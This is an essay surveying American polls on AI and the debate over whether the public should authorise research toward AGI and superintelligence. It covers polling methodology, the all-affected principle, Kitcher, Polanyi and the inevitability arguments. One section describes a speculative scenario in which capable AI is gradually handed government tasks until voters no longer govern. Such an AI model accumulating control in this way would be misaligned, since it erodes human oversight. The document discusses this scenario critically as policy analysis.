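# Public opinion on AI replacing human work and humanity, and the public's say over AI research

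## What is being built, and what polls can show about consent to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that used to take human thought, such as writing a report, programming or diagnosing an illness. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, say they want systems that outperform people at most work, and some are aiming well past that. A few people would welcome a further step, successionism, in which AI takes humanity's place. Whether the public wants any of this is separate from the technical question of whether the labs can achieve it, and most of the people polled so far live in the United States.

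### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its aim in a charter that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers only paid work, so a system could meet it without being able to raise a child. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses a stricter test in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He describes AGI as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond them.

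Usage varies, but AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some pollsters call it superhuman AI.

Several companies now say they are building superintelligence. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writes that Meta is the company mainly focused on "building personal superintelligence for everyone". He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. Suleyman has set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft, though he wants systems that mostly specialise in one field, such as medicine, and have limited autonomy. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) list an automated AI researcher and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth among their goals.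 They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028.

None of these statements presents putting people out of work as the goal. The companies distinguish automation, in which AI does a task or job in place of a person, from augmentation, in which AI helps a person who keeps doing the job and stays responsible for it. Altman and Pachocki write, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." A year earlier, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg contrasted a tool for personal empowerment with a force aimed at replacing large parts of society.

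Zuckerberg also has an economic argument for expecting more employment over time. Computing power is finite, so what a company uses to automate existing jobs isn't available for anything else. If AI can invent things worth more than the savings from automation, it makes sense for the company to use its computing power for invention and leave existing jobs alone. The argument depends on automation remaining less profitable than invention, and if computing became cheap enough, a company could do both. Zuckerberg expects a much harder transition if labs focused on automating office work take the lead. A system that met OpenAI's definition of AGI could do most paid work better than the people now paid for it. Whether employers kept those people on would then depend on prices, laws and what customers prefer.

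All of this concerns research direction, meaning which AI capabilities developers pursue, in what order and how fast. Use of the finished products is a separate matter, since someone can be happy with a chatbot and still object to the project that produced it. Company leaders have said that research direction is partly for the public to decide. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with AI labs alone. On November 30, 2026, he proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Suleyman goes further and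 says he is building the superintelligence he believes the world wants, though he cites no survey to support this.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Whether AI could replace people is already a real question for some kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Models lag on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff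 found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Paid work is a harder test for AI than METR's tasks. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and that score predates GPT-6 Astra. For about one in six of these projects, then, a client could have had acceptable work without hiring anyone. The 16.1% is not a share of all jobs, because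 the index leaves out physical labour and any project that involves dealing with the client directly.

### Expecting, worrying, accepting, forbidding

Headlines about public opinion on AI tend to conflate four things a pollster can ask: what people expect to happen, whether it worries them, whether they would accept it, and whether they want a law to stop it. Here is one question of each kind about superintelligence. Quinnipiac University asked Americans the question about worry in September 2026; the other three are illustrations.

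| What the question measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Expectation | Do you think companies will build superintelligence in the next ten years? |
| Worry | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? |
| Acceptance | Would it be acceptable to you if companies built superintelligence? |
| Support for a policy | Should the government prohibit companies from building superintelligence? |

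Someone's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. A woman who thinks superintelligence is science fiction neither expects it nor worries about it, yet she may find the ambition to build it repugnant and answer no to the third question. Her neighbour thinks it will arrive by 2030 and is frightened of it, but opposes a ban because he believes a foreign company would then build it first. A committed successionist expects AI to displace humanity and isn't worried, because he hopes it will. Many people could accept superintelligence in principle but want the law to forbid it until somebody shows that it is safe.

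Even careful writers sometimes treat concern about a risk as belief that it exists. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds these together and reports that 73% believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The error is small, since it would be odd to be concerned about something you thought impossible. But "somewhat concerned" could describe someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand or at one in three, and the other 27% may include people who think the risk is real but have decided not to dwell on it. Quinnipiac also did not ask in that question what people wanted done. Polls about accepting or banning superintelligence are separate evidence, as are polls about jobs.

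Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that people's thoughts about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into behaviour. The review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, the vast majority of which concern beliefs and judgements rather than feelings or behaviour. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it grew more negative, so rising use is poor evidence that people approve of where the technology is going.

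Acceptance comes closest to consent, but a person who consents also has some idea of what they are agreeing to and could have refused. Pollsters can test respondents' understanding by adding questions about knowledge. They cannot give respondents the power to refuse, because a respondent who says no to superintelligence does not stop anyone from building it.

### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random, either by dialing random telephone numbers or by writing to randomly chosen addresses and recruiting a standing panel from those who reply. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed themselves up, often on a website that pays small rewards for completed surveys. Pollsters weight both kinds, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits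 such as age and education. But weighting can't fix answers from people who click through without reading. In an extreme case cited by Roser, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its probability-based panel.

Even a well-drawn sample misses the true figure by some amount through luck alone, and the margin of error says how large that amount is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is

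1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,400 respondents and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Weighting widens it somewhat. Subgroups have wider margins because they contain fewer people. A poll of 1,400 adults may include only 200 people under 30, and their margin is about 7 points. The formula accounts only for chance in random sampling. It doesn't measure the bias from a loaded question, and it has no firm basis for an opt-in sample, which isn't drawn at random.

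Question wording can distort a poll more than chance in sampling does. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Suppose a pollster splits a sample at random. In one half, 45% agree that "Companies should be free to build superintelligence"; in the other, 65% agree that "Companies should not be free to build superintelligence." The two shares add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the public would have agreed with both statements, and either result alone would be misleading. A pollster can reduce the problem by offering both positions in one question and asking people to choose. Headline figures that rest on agreement with a single statement therefore deserve caution, particularly if the sponsor would like that statement to be popular.

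That is the main reason to ask who paid for a poll. A sponsor with a stake in the answer can choose the question and the timing, and publish only the results it likes, all without falsifying anything. Publishing the full questionnaire is a partial safeguard, since it lets readers see what else respondents heard and in what order.

### Five surveys of Americans

In November 2026 the economist Max Roser applied these cautions when he gathered five recent surveys on Americans' general view of AI. All five used probability samples, were weighted to match US adults, and were published with their full wording. None of the named sponsors is an AI company or a group that campaigns on AI. The margins below come from the formula above, assume a share of 50%, and don't account for weighting.

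| Survey | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | ±2.6 |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | ±1.7 |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | ±1.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | ±2.7 |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | ±1.9 |

More people gave a negative answer than a positive one in all five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% said more concerned, 9% said more excited, and 37% said equally both. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm, 34% said good, and only 11% gave neither answer.

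The negative share is nearly the same in both surveys, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. If the two questions measured the same attitude, this would suggest that most of Pew's middle group would choose the positive side if they had to pick one. The questions don't measure quite the same attitude, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about expected effects. The surveys also differed in method and timing, as Quinnipiac telephoned people in March and Pew surveyed its online panel in June. Still, the comparison is a reason to distrust Pew's ratio of nearly six concerned Americans for every excited one, which is correctly reported but leaves out more than a third of respondents. Quinnipiac's ratio of negative to positive answers is about 1.6 to one.

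Sampling error does not explain either gap. The margin of error on the difference between two answers to the same question is larger than the margin on either answer, but for Quinnipiac it is roughly 5 points, and the gap is 21. Strong feelings are also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. The parties differ less than one might expect: 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited.

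The trend over time is a little less certain because Pew has changed the wording of its question. When Pew first asked it, in 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. That year, Pew opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". It now uses "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one series, and this modest change may explain part of the large shift since then, but probably not all of it.

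In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people felt more positive or negative about AI. They reviewed older surveys of varying quality, mainly from North America and Europe, so opinion may have hardened since, or Roser's stricter selection may have removed some of the noise. They also found that people in China and India were often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain, so the American result can't be assumed to hold worldwide.

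The larger limit on what polls can show about consent is the subject of their questions. Pew's question is about the use of AI in daily life, and therefore about products. Someone fed up with customer service chatbots and someone who wants all work on superintelligence to stop can both answer "more concerned than excited", and Pew would count them as holding the same view.

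## The case for giving the public a say over what AI is developed

A person who dislikes chatbots can mostly avoid them, but nobody can avoid living in a society that AGI has changed. People who think the public should help decide which AI systems companies develop usually start from this difference. In outline, their argument runs as follows:

1. The choice of research direction affects everyone.
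2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
3. Buying an AI product, or declining to buy it, doesn't give people that say.
4. So the direction of AI research needs public authorisation.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because having a say could mean only a chance to object before someone else decides, whereas authorisation means the work can't go ahead without public approval. The premises also leave open whether elected governments already give people their say. Much of the disagreement is about these two points.

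### Why research direction affects everyone

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal say that a few people at very few companies are making a choice about AGI that will profoundly affect everybody. Public debate has mostly been about guardrails, meaning rules that make AI development less harmful. Lazar and Pascal think guardrails are necessary, but they also want a "democratic greenlight", in which the public first decides whether to authorise building AGI at all. They argue that the change would be so large that the public should decide on the goal as well as the safety rules.

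Their main worry would remain even if AGI were safe and did what people asked. Such a system would probably be better than most people at drafting regulations and running government agencies. Officials would have good reason to hand it those tasks, then to let it choose which tasks to take on, and eventually to let it set society's priorities. Each step might look sensible, yet by the end voters would no longer govern. Human supervisors would be a weak safeguard, because decades of research on automation suggest that people do badly when their only job is to step in at critical moments. The forecast is speculative, since voters might notice and take the powers back. If it is right, people who have never used a chatbot would be affected as much as anyone else.

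Less dramatic effects, such as changes in wages or in who can find work, are enough to support the first premise. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, political scientist Baobao Zhang (2024) cites OpenAI's rehiring of Sam Altman after its independent board removed him as evidence that technology executives have the final say in decisions affecting billions of people.

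The premise is less convincing for routine research. A slightly cheaper way to train a model affects hardly anyone outside the company, and a public vote on it would be silly. The argument is strongest for large aims, such as superintelligence or OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher, which are few enough for the public to debate.

### Who should have a vote

Philosophers call the second premise the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can barely control. Working out who counts as affected is much harder.

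The philosopher Robert Goodin gave an influential answer in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and restated it in *Democratically Binding* (2011). Giving a vote only to the people whom a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose a country votes on whether to fund AI that could replace call centre workers. If the vote passes, workers in the Philippines lose their jobs and should have had a vote. If it fails, nothing changes for them, so they apparently had no claim to one.

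Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda. Almost everyone in the world then qualifies to vote on almost every decision, and he accepts a single global democracy as the ideal. He grants that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers. He isn't worried about including too many voters, because he assumes people with no stake will vote at random and won't change the result. That seems optimistic, since people often hold strong opinions about things that don't affect them.

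*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that the principle, read this way, can no longer draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. This matters less than usual for AGI, since the first premise is that AGI affects everyone. It does count against national solutions, because an American referendum on superintelligence would leave out about 96% of humanity.

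Theorists also disagree about whether votes should be equal. Some think a person's influence should be proportional to their stake. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, this view fits better with an understanding of democracy as a way of adding up interests. Under this approach, a 25-year-old translator would have more say over language models than a retired judge.

Future people have a great deal at stake and can't vote. Parents can look after the interests of children they know and love, but Goodin doubts that this kind of guardianship can extend much beyond them. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from now. (Goodin mistakenly gives 256.) Nobody can feel a parent's concern for that many strangers. He suggests legal duties to future generations instead, perhaps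 with a commissioner to enforce them, and he thinks a majority that overrode those duties would be acting undemocratically. One generation also has no right to take away a later one's freedom to make its own laws.

It seems to follow that even a worldwide majority could not legitimately authorise AI that permanently ended human control of government. But concern for future people might also count against a long prohibition, if AI would have cured diseases they will suffer from. Under Goodin's principle, today's public is one party to the decision, and there are limits on what it may approve.

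Other philosophers reject the all-affected principle altogether. According to *Defining the demos*, democracy is about people acting together, so the right response to outsiders' interests is to limit what a group may do to them. For example, my neighbour's right not to be injured by me doesn't give him a vote on how I live. On a related view, only people whom the decision-maker can coerce are owed a say. A frontier lab can't fine or imprison anyone, so it would owe outsiders no vote, although it may still owe them protection from harm.

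This is a serious challenge to the second premise, but it weakens the conclusion less, because somebody still has to decide how much risk a company may impose on others before it counts as an injury. In a democracy, the public and its representatives normally decide that through the law.

### Why a purchase isn't a vote

AI companies often use "democratising AI" to mean letting more people use it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the phrase in *Democratising AI*.

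| What people call democratising | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI products | A chatbot that needs no technical skill |
| Development | More people can build or modify AI | Stability AI letting anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion |
| Profits | More people share the money AI makes | A "windfall clause", under which a company commits to giving away part of any enormous profits |
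| Governance | More people influence whether, how and by whom AI is developed, used and shared | Referendums, legislation, citizens' assemblies |

Of the four kinds of AI democratization, only democratic governance gives people a say over the direction of research, and it can conflict with the other three. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for discovering drugs, which mainly benefits a small group of pharmaceutical researchers but could also help someone design chemical weapons. A public that knew this might vote to license a few users and exclude everyone else, which would make the AI's use less democratic but its governance more so. Seger and colleagues think governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

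OpenAI and Meta promise everyone access to powerful personal AI, but both could fully keep that promise without ever asking whether people wanted such systems to exist. An essay at New Global Politics argues more generally that access achieves democracy only partly at best, because democracy depends on a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions.

Markets reveal only some of what people want. A company whose products nobody buys eventually runs out of money, but customers can only react to what a company has already built, and the rich have more to spend than the poor. Refusing to buy a product also offers little protection from it. An illustrator who boycotts image generators still competes with people who use them, and may end up using one to keep her clients. This pressure could help explain why Americans have been using AI more while liking it less.

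Some companies also ask the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome these efforts but don't regard them as democratic control, because the company still chooses which questions to ask. They expect the return on tens of billions of dollars of investment to take priority over the public interest when the two conflict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) sets a higher standard that includes collective input into the infrastructure, objectives and design of AI systems, as well as the data they learn from.

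*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes that transparency is no substitute for legitimacy, which requires democratic authorisation. It discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a public document on what Claude should value and how it should act. Readers can see and criticise the company's reasoning, but they can't vote out the people who wrote it.

### Well-ordered science

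Even if the public is entitled to a say, a straightforward vote may be a bad way to give it one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher worries about the "tyranny of ignorance", in which uninformed opinions settle which questions scientists study. He also rejects letting scientists alone decide, because research now shapes the lives of people whose needs scientists can easily overlook. His alternative is well-ordered science, which he summarises in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013).

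Science is well ordered when its agenda matches the one that representatives of every point of view, including those of people in poor countries and of people not yet born, would choose after an informed discussion. Experts would tell the representatives what researchers know and which lines of work look promising, and correct their factual errors. The representatives would then reconsider what they want in light of this. Finally, they would look for a research plan that advances everyone's projects as far as possible without neglecting anyone's, and decide how to divide the available money and effort.

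This differs from a vote because the participants can change their minds and must consider one another's needs. A small group with a severe problem would lose most votes, but it might persuade people who were trying to find a plan acceptable to all. Kitcher's main example is medical research, where he expects the representatives to fund work on equally tractable diseases in proportion to the suffering each causes. By that standard, nationally funded research gave many diseases of the poor less than a hundredth of their fair share.

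Basic research could continue under this process. The representatives would learn about cases like Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on fruit flies, which eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine. They would also rule some questions out, such as how to build the equivalent of a nuclear bomb from ingredients anyone can buy. For AI, they would have to compare AGI with narrower systems, such as the medical AI that Suleyman favours.

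Kitcher says it would be absurd to try to actually hold this discussion. Nobody knows how it would end, so Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, concludes that the ideal provides no benchmark for judging a real research agenda. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, adds that many of the benefits of democracy come from practising it. Taking part may make people better citizens, for example, which an imagined discussion can't do. A hypothetical public is also easy to abuse, since any company can claim that well-informed people would approve of its plans, and Suleyman already says he is building the superintelligence the world wants.

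Keren also objects that people have a right to decide, within limits, how to use their own property. This objection matters more for AI than for Kitcher's medical example, because private investors pay for much of the work at frontier labs. But ownership doesn't normally entitle anyone to impose serious risks on other people, so how far this right protects the labs depends on whether their research does that.

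*Science's Social Responsibility*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes Kitcher for setting up two extremes and so avoiding the most plausible versions of each. The criticism seems fair, because few people want to run science by uninformed majority vote. The realistic democratic option is an elected legislature that takes expert advice.

Kitcher suggests surveying the state of research and the full range of human needs, then having a small representative group study both and recommend how to balance them. This would probably expose large distortions like the one in medical research. It would be less decisive on superintelligence, because experts disagree about the central facts, including whether anyone could control it, and they can't correct the group's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

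### What would count as "strong public buy-in"

The most prominent demand for public authorisation so far is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that it had more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

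Because both conditions must be met, the prohibition would continue if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it. Some supporters describe the statement more mildly, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His description leaves out the requirement for public support.

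The statement doesn't define buy-in. A poll would be the easiest test, but the institute's leaders have interpreted their own poll loosely. It found that 5% of US adults supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone who did not back the status quo, whatever they wanted instead. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said the institute had asked "humanity" whether this was OK, although the poll covered only the United States. If a similar poll next year found 51% in favour of superintelligence, it's hard to believe that the signatories would consider their condition met.

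A referendum or an act of a legislature would carry more weight because it could bind companies. But a simple majority might still not be enough. Goodin notes that democracies have good reason to require more for big decisions, such as amending a constitution, and to protect minorities. It is also unclear whose majority should count. If every country had to agree, a single small state could block superintelligence for everyone, but if a majority of the world's population were enough, whole countries could have to live with a technology that most of their citizens had rejected.

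The procedure for giving the public a say also matters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists conditions under which the public's role in writing AI rules is more than ceremonial: representation must be credible, proceedings must be open and reviewable, and institutions must either adopt the public's proposals or justify departing from them. Meeting these conditions still doesn't amount to public authorisation, because an institution could meet them all and go ahead against the public's proposals, as long as it justified doing so.

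People can also change their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the power to revoke consent as part of democratic legitimacy. This connects the statement's two conditions, because the public could not withdraw its approval of a superintelligent system that nobody could shut down.

On a demanding reading, buy-in would require well-informed people in many countries to approve a specific project by clear majorities, through a binding procedure, and to be able to stop it later. Under a standing prohibition, superintelligence would stay illegal if the public were divided or indifferent. The signatories presumably accept this because they think a mistake could be irreversible. People who expect great benefits from superintelligence will think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to prohibit it.

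### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls don't answer any real demand for legitimacy, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also argues that the public has its own moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

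Consulting the public on AI takes time and money, and a lobbyist is more likely to turn up than a nurse working double shifts. Organisers can reduce this imbalance by choosing participants by lottery and paying them, as some citizens' assemblies do. They can also limit the cost by asking the public about fewer things. A serious public process on the single decision of whether to permit superintelligence would cost far less than involving the public in every design choice at every company.

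Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that people have a claim to be heard even when hearing them doesn't improve the outcome, because developers who ignore them aren't treating them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants didn't think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after discussing and trying out alternatives, even though 80% of the groups then left the division unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that having a say matters in itself, but admit that participants may have discovered that the algorithm's division was the best available. Dividing goods within a group is also very different from making a decision about AGI.

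Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratising AI in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

The strength of the redundancy objection depends on what public authorisation means. Existing institutions are a less demanding alternative to mass participation, but if authorisation means that a legislature must approve the most ambitious projects, the public would give its approval through those institutions. Himmelreich concludes that the question is mainly how to democratise AI, rather than whether to, and he would do it by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. That is compatible with the four-step argument, provided that governments actually take the decision. A parliament's power to prohibit superintelligence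 does not count as authorisation if it has never debated the matter.

Seger and colleagues also favour using existing institutions where possible, and mention a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs may be sold. They warn that such efforts can get stuck in ordinary political disputes and only work for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. For example, an act of Congress could bind OpenAI and Meta but would give no say to the call centre workers in the Philippines.

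## The case for leaving AI research to scientists, companies and markets

Himmelreich would have government institutions handle AI and ask less of the public at large. Other sceptics go further and think research direction shouldn't be a political decision at all. They make four main arguments, any of which can be accepted without the others. Scientists do their best work when nobody directs them. People already consent to AI by using it. Full automation will come whatever anyone decides. And a country that held back would let a rival take the lead because of a decision by voters who don't understand the subject.

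### Freedom of research

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting scientists choose their own problems. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers has to finish as fast as possible. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone would fail, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. The helpers do best when they work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others see what has become possible and act on it. A supervisor who told everyone where to look would limit the group to what one person can notice.

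Scientists coordinate in much the same way, by reading one another's published results. Each understands only a tiny fraction of science but can judge the work of neighbouring specialists, and these overlapping judgements cover all of science. A planner can't collect this knowledge in one place. Practical uses are also hard to foresee. On a BBC programme in January 1945, someone asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

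The bomb is an awkward example for Polanyi, because a government built it through a huge programme with a fixed goal. He was describing academic science and said he had set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. The philosopher Márta Fehér notes that he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge.

Frontier labs mostly do applied work, and they lack the features that make the jigsaw method work. The method requires helpers to see one another's pieces, but the labs keep many of their methods secret. Their managers set the large goals, and their investors expect a return. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a company goal, and Polanyi expected this kind of central direction to bring science almost to a standstill. If directed research works for OpenAI, a public body might be able to direct research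 too, though perhaps less well. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, also finds in Polanyi a warning about economic influence on science, and thinks people should take it seriously while moderating Polanyi's main conclusions.

Polanyi's argument is much stronger as a defence of university research, and as a warning to governments against trying to pick the most promising methods. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but thinks the overall direction of technology can still be systematically distorted. A government that agreed with him could discourage one type of AI and leave researchers to work out how to build the others.

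Polanyi's main objection does not apply to a prohibition on superintelligence either. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. He thought a society could stop a whole branch of science, though he didn't recommend it, and gave the Soviet Union's 25-year halt to genetics as an example. People who want to prohibit superintelligence are asking to halt one branch of research.

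### Consent through use

More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice. Many economists trust such choices, which they call revealed preferences, more than poll answers as evidence of what people want. On this view, if someone tells Pew that AI worries her and then has a chatbot write her cover letter, her use of the chatbot shows what she really thinks. Companies also have to keep earning her approval, since she can cancel a subscription at any time but may wait years for an election.

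Using a product is good evidence that it's worth having. It is much weaker evidence that the user is glad the product exists, because her choice doesn't change what everyone else does. Suppose that Ana, a freelance translator, translates 10 pages a day at $20 a page. With an AI tool that costs $10 a day, she could translate 20. If she were the only translator with the tool, the price would stay at $20. If all the others use it, there is about twice as much translation for sale, and the price drops to, say, $8. Her daily income, after paying for the tool, would be:

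| | Other translators don't use AI | Other translators use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't use AI | $200 | $80 |
| Ana uses AI | $390 | $150 |

Ana is better off using the tool whatever the others do. The others face the same choice, so everyone uses it, and each ends up with $150 a day instead of $200. Ana would now pay up to $80 a day to keep the tool, so she looks like a loyal customer to the company that sells it, even though its arrival has made her poorer.

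The result depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price fell only to $14, Ana would earn $270 a day and be better off, and she would break even at $10.50. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an essay by the economist Anton Korinek for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists this response among the factors that determine whether an innovation helps workers. Korinek also describes a worse case, in which machines can do the whole job and their cost sets the wage. If AI could produce an acceptable page by itself for $1, few customers would pay Ana much more.

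This doesn't mean society should give up the tool. Customers get twice as many pages and pay $12 less for each, so they gain more than the translators lose and could in principle compensate them. A defender of markets can also fairly say that nobody has a right to a price that competitors can undercut. But these are arguments for competition and its total benefits, and they would hold even if Ana had objected from the start.

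Someone who subscribes to an AI product for help with spreadsheets also funds whatever the company does next, which may include work on superintelligence whether or not she wants it.

### Whether anyone could stop it

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that aims to automate all work, think that what people want makes little difference in the long run. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

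One argument for this position is that people discover technologies in an order that nature mostly fixes. Nobody can invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, and once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs, like the Spanish, had street grids, currency, tax officials and the concept of zero, despite more than 10,000 years of separate development.

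Barnett and colleagues also consider technologies that societies seem to have refused. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. AI that replaces workers, they argue, offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Companies and countries that only use AI to help workers will therefore lose to those that use it to replace them.

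Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up on aluminium, Héroult would still have succeeded. But hardly anyone was trying to stop these inventions, so they don't show that a society can't decide against one. A list of inventions also leaves out everything people could have developed but never did.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, such as geoengineering and human genetic modification. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can also be surprisingly weak when nobody is holding a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on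 bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

These cases are evidence against the claim that technologies arrive soon after they become possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, since penicillin did become a drug and the ban on strep A trials did end. Barnett and colleagues could also say that none of the examples promised profits as quick as those from AI that does office work. But that defence could explain away almost any counterexample. If 30 years without human cloning is only a delay, it's hard to say how long a refusal would have to last to count against the claim.

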